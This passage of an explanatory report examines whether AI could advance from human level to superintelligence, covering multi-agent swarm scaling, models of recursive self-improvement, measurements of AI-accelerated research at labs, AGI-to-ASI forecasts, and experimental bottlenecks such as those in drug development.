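independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, ten advisers are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a million are worth ten. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

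Running many copies is more useful when answers can be checked automatically, because then only one copy has to be right. If each attempt at a proof has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if all the copies share a blind spot, each may have no chance of succeeding. The Go program KataGo, for example, misjudged stones arranged in a ring, and a million copies of it would all have made the same mistake.

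*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a team gains from adding agents. The effect is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling. Researchers run a small trial to estimate how the number of agents contributing independent evidence grows with team size. A law with two parameters describes this growth. If one of them, β, is close to zero, the team has a hard ceiling, but if it is above zero, more agents still add something.

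Adding different agents to a team can help more than adding identical ones. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models, prompts or tools could do as well as 16 identical ones. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that eight-agent teams that mixed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than teams that used only one model. Exact copying is therefore less useful for solving hard problems than it first appears. But developers could train copies to differ, and Trammell expects AI teams eventually to be more varied than human teams because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

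### What experiments with teams of agents found

Early experiments had conflicting results on how many agents are useful. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), some researchers found that performance peaked at three or four agents. Others found modest improvements up to 40 agents when the agents simply voted. The performance of one system with more than a thousand agents improved logarithmically, so each doubling of the team improved it by about the same amount.

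Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and the system combined their results. In the other three, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents talked directly to each other, or both. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

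The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams of independent agents multiplied errors 17.2-fold, but a coordinator that checked the work reduced this to 4.4-fold. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

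Because the experiment fixed the total computing budget, each member of a team could do less thinking than an agent working alone. The results therefore show how best to divide a given amount of computing, and may understate what extra copies could add if computing were plentiful. The experiment also tested small teams, not groups close to the size of a research field. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases set aside to test it.

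Too much discussion can also hurt performance. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance typically rose and then fell as the number of agents increased, while token use grew with the square of that number. On logic and abstract algebra, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one, because the agents' lines of reasoning interfered with each other.

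Toby Ord measured the value of a swarm by asking how many tokens a single agent would need to do equally well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises the results. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent but could finish in half the time. Multiplying the number of agents by ten was worth multiplying a single agent's tokens by

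10^λ

which came to between 3 and 5, so λ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use the same parameter for teams of human researchers, who also duplicate each other's work.

If this pattern continued, using a million agents would be worth as much as giving one agent 1,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens. But it might not continue. Under Amdahl's law, if a third of a task had to be done sequentially, four agents would also finish it in half the time one agent takes, but a million agents could never finish it more than three times as fast as one. The result for four agents fits either pattern, so it is weak evidence about a million.

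In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that swarms save time but add much less intelligence, because their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. That is compatible with Ord's figures. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds five points to a test score, a million agents would add 15 to 21 points, which is useful but far less than a millionfold improvement.

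The largest swarm to produce a famous result was OpenAI's. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026) reports that the 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. The proof shows that a large swarm can do research at the highest level, but not how much the number of agents contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100 agents, or to one agent for much longer.

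Coordination is also improving. Most teams of agents have relied on instructions that tell general-purpose models how to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this would change. In *s³* (2026), researchers trained agents by rewarding the whole team's success, and the agents learned for themselves how to share information and divide up the search. They did better than independent agents with the same training and token budgets, and kept an advantage in teams larger than those they had trained in. When researchers rewarded each agent separately, cooperation broke down.

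The coding company Cursor found a similar improvement on a practical task. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared an old and a new swarm that each built the database program SQLite from scratch. The new one coordinated better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. So the results from one generation of swarms are a poor guide to the limits of the next.

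### Many ordinary minds and one Einstein

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Four strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Another million voters would probably not have changed the result, because voters can choose a brilliant move only if somebody suggests it and the others recognise that it is good.

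Groups can also be less sensible than their members. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) makes this objection to the claim that AI agents will become superintelligent by working together as people do. If agents trust one another too readily, a persuasive mistake can spread through the whole group.

Firms and research fields can do things that no individual could. Nobody could design and build a modern airliner alone, however intelligent they were, because it requires more knowledge than one person can learn and more work than one person can do in a lifetime. When two teams at the particle physics laboratory CERN combined their measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson in 2015, their paper had 5,154 authors. Einstein depended on other people too. His friend Marcel Grossmann showed him the geometry he needed for general relativity. Genewein and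 colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed the theory if he had had to grow his own food.

These examples show that groups can do far more than individuals on work they can divide, but not that a group can replace an individual's insight. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams were more likely to disrupt a field with new ones. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of project large teams choose, but it counts against the idea that numbers alone produce breakthroughs.

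In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) nevertheless predict that superintelligence will be collective and social and will include people. They reject the picture of one enormous mind.

What a large group of copies could achieve depends on which mind developers copy. A million copies of a median professional would resemble a very large company with no outstanding scientists. If the AI were as good as a gifted human in every field, every copy could be as capable as the few people who now lead those fields. No such group has ever existed. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that even a million Einsteins on one project would face diminishing returns, since they would spend much of their time on routine work. But they could work on different projects, and no one of Einstein's ability has ever worked on most scientific questions.

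Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than a person, would not amount to ASI. Their view is convincing for work such as writing software, searching for proofs or designing chips, where the AIs could divide the task and check the results. It is less convincing for a problem that depends on one new idea. Faster copies would have more chances to find the idea, but if even a gifted human could never find it, however long they thought, only quality superintelligence could.

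## Whether self-improvement would close the gap or stall

Millions of copies of an AI could work on AI research. If they built a better AI, which then built a better one, AI might go from the human level to far beyond it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. It could lead to the intelligence explosion Good described, or it could fade out, with each round adding less than the one before. The outcome depends on whether each better AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

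### The growth equation

Many models of the process use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is a measure of AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, k sets the overall pace, and r sets how strongly progress feeds back on itself. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
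| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 3,125 | infinite |

When r is 0, A rises in a straight line. When r is between 0 and 1, A rises faster each year, but its percentage growth rate falls. At 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. The equation might still describe a long period of growth before it stops fitting.

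Ord derives r from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding, as it did for swarms of agents. Twice as many researchers make progress only 2^λ times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same researchers' percentage rate of progress falls by a factor of 2^β.

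Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A is its efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given computer can run. With an amount of computing C, the supply of labour is L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, because each doubling of A speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

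The border between explosive and ordinary growth is less dramatic than it sounds. If the first doubling of A takes two years, the next nine go like this:

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 12 years |
| 0 | The same | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 40 years |

Even in the last row, where growth is slowing down, A rises about a thousandfold in 40 years.

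### Estimates of crowding and difficulty

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. While growth is steady, extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. A ratio above 1 means explosive growth once AI does the research.

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort had therefore doubled 4.2 times while the transistor count doubled 21.5 times, or about 5 times for each doubling of research effort. For the productivity of the whole US economy, their figures give only about 0.3 doublings for each doubling of research effort.

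Estimates for software fall between these two. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several:

| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

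Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. All the estimates come from periods when people did most of the research and computing power was growing fast, so they may not apply to AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips.

Besides improving software, AI could speed up its own progress by designing better chips, building more chip factories, or growing the economy so that it can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates such feedback loops together and finds that fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology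 and 80% for chip production. By these estimates, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are the ones that depend on factories, which take years to build.

### Why generation time matters

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so AI benefits from each discovery immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

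Each generation adds a finite amount to A. For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many generations would have to happen before that date, so generation times would have to shrink towards zero. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares A, which starts at 2. After five years A is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits, but it never becomes infinite. If each generation instead took half as long as the one before, adding 1 to A each time would be enough for a singularity.

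Even if the time each generation took shrank towards zero, the total time could still grow without limit, as it would if generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a simple case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The doubling times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. This is the λ − β = 1 row of the table above, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

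But if some step, such as making the new chips, always takes at least three months, the singularity disappears:

| Doublings | Increase in speed | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | Just under 4 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | About a millionfold | Just under 4 years | 7.75 years |

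With the minimum, growth settles into an exponential of four doublings a year. Ord's correction therefore rules out reaching infinity in a finite time but still allows an enormous increase.

Real generation times vary widely. Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades, developing a better training method takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software that manages its own prompts and tools in seconds. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops also made progress. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

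### How a ceiling turns the curve into an S

None of this includes an upper limit. The simplest way to add one to exponential growth is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, it grows at 99% of the rate it would have without a ceiling. At half of K the rate has halved, and at 90% only a tenth of it is left. The result is an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and ends almost flat.

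The height of the ceiling has almost no effect on the early part of the curve. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After four years, A is 52 if the ceiling is 1,000 and 55 if it is a million, a difference too small to notice in noisy data. After ten years, A is 957 with the lower ceiling and about 21,600 with the higher one. So a smooth record of exponential progress up to the human level is compatible with a plateau soon afterwards or much later.

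Population growth shows how badly an extrapolation can fail. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model that fitted past growth well and projected an infinite world population by 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

Ord expects growth during an intelligence explosion to speed up as AI takes over the research, then continue exponentially at a faster rate than before once generation times can't fall any further, and flatten as it nears a ceiling on hardware, algorithms or data.

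### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the derivation of r, A measures how efficiently the AIs doing research can run, and their ability is assumed to stay constant. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. He treats the labour explosion as a rough minimum, because the AIs could also choose to work on making themselves more intelligent.

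Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress, both of which a self-sustaining explosion in software needs. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

If people still have to do some of the tasks, they become the bottleneck however cheap AI gets. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks that AI can do, the most research that unlimited AI labour could produce is

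L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, so that it cannot make up for it at all, automating 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times as productive. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. Greater capability raises this limit, but without greater efficiency it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

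Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, just above the 1 that an explosion needs. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45, which relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Under this assumption and another about how many long tasks there are, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. This is too simple because AI's abilities are uneven, and some short tasks, such as choosing between two research directions, may be among the last that AI learns.

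When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. A more dependable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement, compared with 85% of cases in the fastest fifth.

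Even unlimited efficiency might not produce an ASI, because the evaluation problem would remain. Ord notes that an AI with infinite computing power could still do poorly in fields where nobody can score its answers.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such claims need extraordinary evidence and that their defenders have not supplied it.

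Much of Thorstad's case is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad expects AI research to become less productive too, whoever does it, because the easy discoveries are made first. But the models already include this effect, which β measures. A positive β slows growth, but prevents explosive growth only if β is at least as large as λ. Thorstad's main example from computing is the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. The same figures give a λ/β of about 5, and a β that small relative to λ would not prevent explosive growth.

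His objection that transistors are not intelligence is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is partly due to the scales used to measure performance, such as Elo ratings. Still, if each modest step in ability needs ten times as much computing, a thousandfold rise in efficiency could bring only three steps.

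Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical constraints. By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI cannot speed up limit the speed of the whole process, and someone still has to mine materials, build factories and generate power. These are good reasons to expect a minimum time between generations of AI, but weaker reasons to expect a low ceiling on intelligence, because the physical limits on computing are far above what today's computers can do.

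Thorstad's criticism weakens two philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design computers. Bostrom listed ways a new AI might improve quickly, such as reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason why they would keep helping long enough to produce an explosion.

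Thorstad gives good reasons not to be confident of an intelligence explosion. But he does not show that AI would stop near the human level, and crossing the gap to ASI does not require accelerating growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

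AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. A laboratory that went from 1,000 of these researchers to a million without getting more chips would have many more ideas than it could test.

A simple way to model this is to let research output be L^a × E^(1−a), where L is labour, E is the number of experiments, and a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much research. With E fixed, the exponent in the growth equation falls to

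r = 1 + aλ − β

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Without the bottleneck, r is 1.2 and growth is explosive. With a at 0.5, r is 0.9, so growth slows.

E need not stay fixed, because better algorithms make experiments cheaper too. If the cost of experiments fell as fast as the cost of AI researchers, the bottleneck would disappear. But some improvements work only in very large models, so researchers have to test them at full size. A study that Tadepalli cites examined a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If this is typical, software progress would slow sharply once computing power stopped growing.

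Tom Davidson, an economist at Forethought, sees some evidence against the most severe kind of bottleneck, in which research can go no faster than its supply of computing power. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he notes that AI labour has recently made research at Anthropic about twice as fast, although the growth of computing power has not accelerated. But the bottleneck could still appear later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

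*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) reaches a conclusion much like Ord's in a different way. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration. It adds that improvements shared between companies could make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company is.

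### What current measurements show

METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

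The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but systematic errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

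Ordinary research work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would be only about 18 months behind the benchmark, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

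Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If AI can carry out experiments but can't tell which ones are worth doing, people remain the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model.

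The companies publish their own measures of how much research AI does:

- **OpenAI, output:** In September 2026 its agents were producing more than three days of research work for each day its human researchers worked, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports.
- **OpenAI, success rate:** In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.
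- **Anthropic, share of work:** The company sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

These numbers don't measure how much AI speeds up research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the three-day figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents may do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models, and a task that takes 1% of staff time may delay everything else.

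METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the feedback itself. After eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

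Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private estimate was a factor just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

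The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all of which mainly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier.

A doubling of pace is strong evidence that AI already helps to build AI, but it doesn't show whether r is above 1. Evidence that it is would be a speed-up that kept growing as AI improved, without extra chips or staff. Ord warns that even this would not be conclusive, because strong returns over a limited period can weaken later and weak returns can recover. Generation times would be useful evidence, but none of these figures includes them.

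### Forecasts of the time from AGI to ASI

The best-known survey on this question dates from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts to suppose that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI. The experts then estimated how likely it was that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within 30.

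The 75% figure depends heavily on who replied. The median was 90% among the 72 of 170 respondents who had attended conferences on AGI, and 50% among the 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Both groups thought a jump to superintelligence within two years was unlikely, giving it a 15% and 5% chance respectively.

In 2022, AI Impacts asked a much larger group a similar question, and the median answer was a 60% chance within 30 years. Its question assumed a higher starting point, with machines already able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

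More recent forecasts come mostly from models of automated research, and the gap is much shorter in many of them. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, expected superintelligence roughly a year after AI overtook the best human programmers. The same year Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

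| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Typical human in most professions | Far above every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts (2022) | Better and cheaper than people at every task | Vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Better than the best programmers | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
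| Davidson and colleagues | Fully automated software research | Singularity in the simulation | Within 6 years |

The intervals in the table start and end at different milestones, so the shorter ones do not reflect greater optimism alone. An AI that outperforms every programmer could still be below the human median at many other things, in which case part of Kokotajlo and Lifland's year would come before AGI. The six-year interval ends when a quantity becomes infinite, which Ord argues cannot happen in any real process with a minimum generation time.

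The time it takes to get from AGI to ASI depends as much on the size of the gap as on the pace of research. Suppose human researchers alone would need 20 years. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating, which would shorten the wait to between seven and ten years. A tenfold speed-up would shorten it to two years. But if ASI means a system that can outperform tens of thousands of experts, as Genewein and colleagues define it, human researchers might need 60 years. Research two to three times faster would then shorten the wait to between 20 and 30 years, and a tenfold speed-up would shorten it to six.

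## Whether greater intelligence keeps producing greater results

An ASI's achievements will depend on more than its intelligence, just as even the most gifted surgeon needs an operating theatre. The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves when its intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. These returns could be high in one field and close to zero in another.

### What intelligence needs to work with

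Economists call the extra output from one more worker, with the same land and machinery, the marginal return to labour. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, applies the idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 80 pilots, hiring 20 more pilots puts 20 more planes in the air, but hiring another 20 doesn't help because every plane already has a pilot.

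Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would still hold it back:

- The speed of the physical world: cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until another has finished.
- Missing data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
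- Complexity: some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints: laws, habits and ethics rule out many shortcuts. Nuclear power works, but regulation and fear have limited its use.
- Physical law: nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Of the limits on what intelligence can achieve, only physical law is completely fixed. An air force with too many pilots can build more planes, and an AI that lacks data can design a better instrument to collect it. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to constrain AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. In the same field, greater intelligence may add almost nothing over a week but an enormous amount over ten years.

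### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly, who rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, also calls intelligence "only one factor in progress" (Kelly, 2017). *Thinkism*, an essay on Kelly's blog The Technium, argues against the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every published paper, because the papers do not contain all the necessary facts. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but someone has to check them against real cells or atoms, which do not speed up. Kelly expects a superhuman AI to accelerate science, but not to transform the world the day after it appears.

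The history of astronomy supports both sides. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night of looking. Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury and predicted another planet, Vulcan, which astronomers searched for over decades but which does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier had reported more than 50 years earlier. Existing data can reveal far more than people have noticed, but good reasoning from it can still be wrong, and astronomers needed telescope observations to learn that Le Verrier was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

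Kelly's argument does not apply to mathematics, which needs no experiments. In other fields, better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a discovery takes. Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible causes, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or a no. Testing the causes one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If a scientist could test any group of causes together, ten experiments would be enough, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A well-equipped laboratory could run all ten at once. Better thinking would then have cut the search from 42 years to one month, but it could not cut it further, because each experiment takes a month.

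Amodei expects gains of this kind in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Researchers knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

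Much of that delay came from a lack of data rather than a lack of clever ideas, as Kelly would have predicted. In 1987 researchers had seen only a strange repeating pattern in a bacterium's DNA. They connected it with immunity in 2005, once public databases held enough virus genomes to show that bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA.

Amodei thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, but strongly doubts that it could fit 100 years into one. A critic in the online discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* finds this too cautious and asks how anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks to progress can't be bypassed. Nobody can be confident of that, which justifies a wide range of forecasts but not the assumption that every bottleneck will disappear.

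### How much faster AI could develop a drug

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of developing a drug usually takes and how often a project makes it through.

| Stage | Typical time | Survival rate | How far thinking could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that affects the target | 1 year | 80% | A lot |
| Turn it into a promising compound | 1.5 years | 75% | A lot |
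| Refine the compound | 2 years | 85% | A lot, though chemists must still make and test it |
| Test safety in animals | 1 year | 69% | A little |
| Phase 1: small safety trial in people | 1.5 years | 54% | A little |
| Phase 2: first test of whether it works | 2.5 years | 34% | Mainly by finding a stronger drug |
| Phase 3: large trial | 2.5 years | 70% | Mainly by finding a stronger drug |
| Apply for approval and launch | 1.5 years | 91% | Somewhat, by speeding up the paperwork |

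The total is 13.5 years, not counting the decades scientists may need to understand the disease and choose a target. If AI cut the first three stages from 4.5 years to six months, the total would fall by only 30%, to 9.5 years.

AI could achieve more by reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials. Only 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients. If better choices of target and molecule doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, twice as many would reach patients, although no trial would run any faster.

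Stronger drugs also need smaller trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two treatments, by the usual statistical standard, each group needs roughly

16p(1 − p)/d² patients

where p is the average recovery rate across the two groups and d is the difference between them. Suppose half of patients recover on the old treatment. If 55% recover on the new drug, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If 90% recover, about 21 are enough. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months.

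Safety testing is harder to shorten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. If the harm takes five years to appear, they have to wait that long unless they know of an early warning sign. Anti-ageing drugs have the same problem, and Amodei thinks they will depend on finding a reliable measure of ageing that responds quickly.

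Testing the COVID-19 vaccines took months even though everyone hurried. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, though that speed rested on years of earlier research into related viruses. The United States authorised the vaccine nine months after the first volunteer was injected. Part of that time was spent waiting for enough of the 30,000 people in the main trial to catch the disease. By the final analysis, 196 had caught it, of whom 185 had received the placebo.

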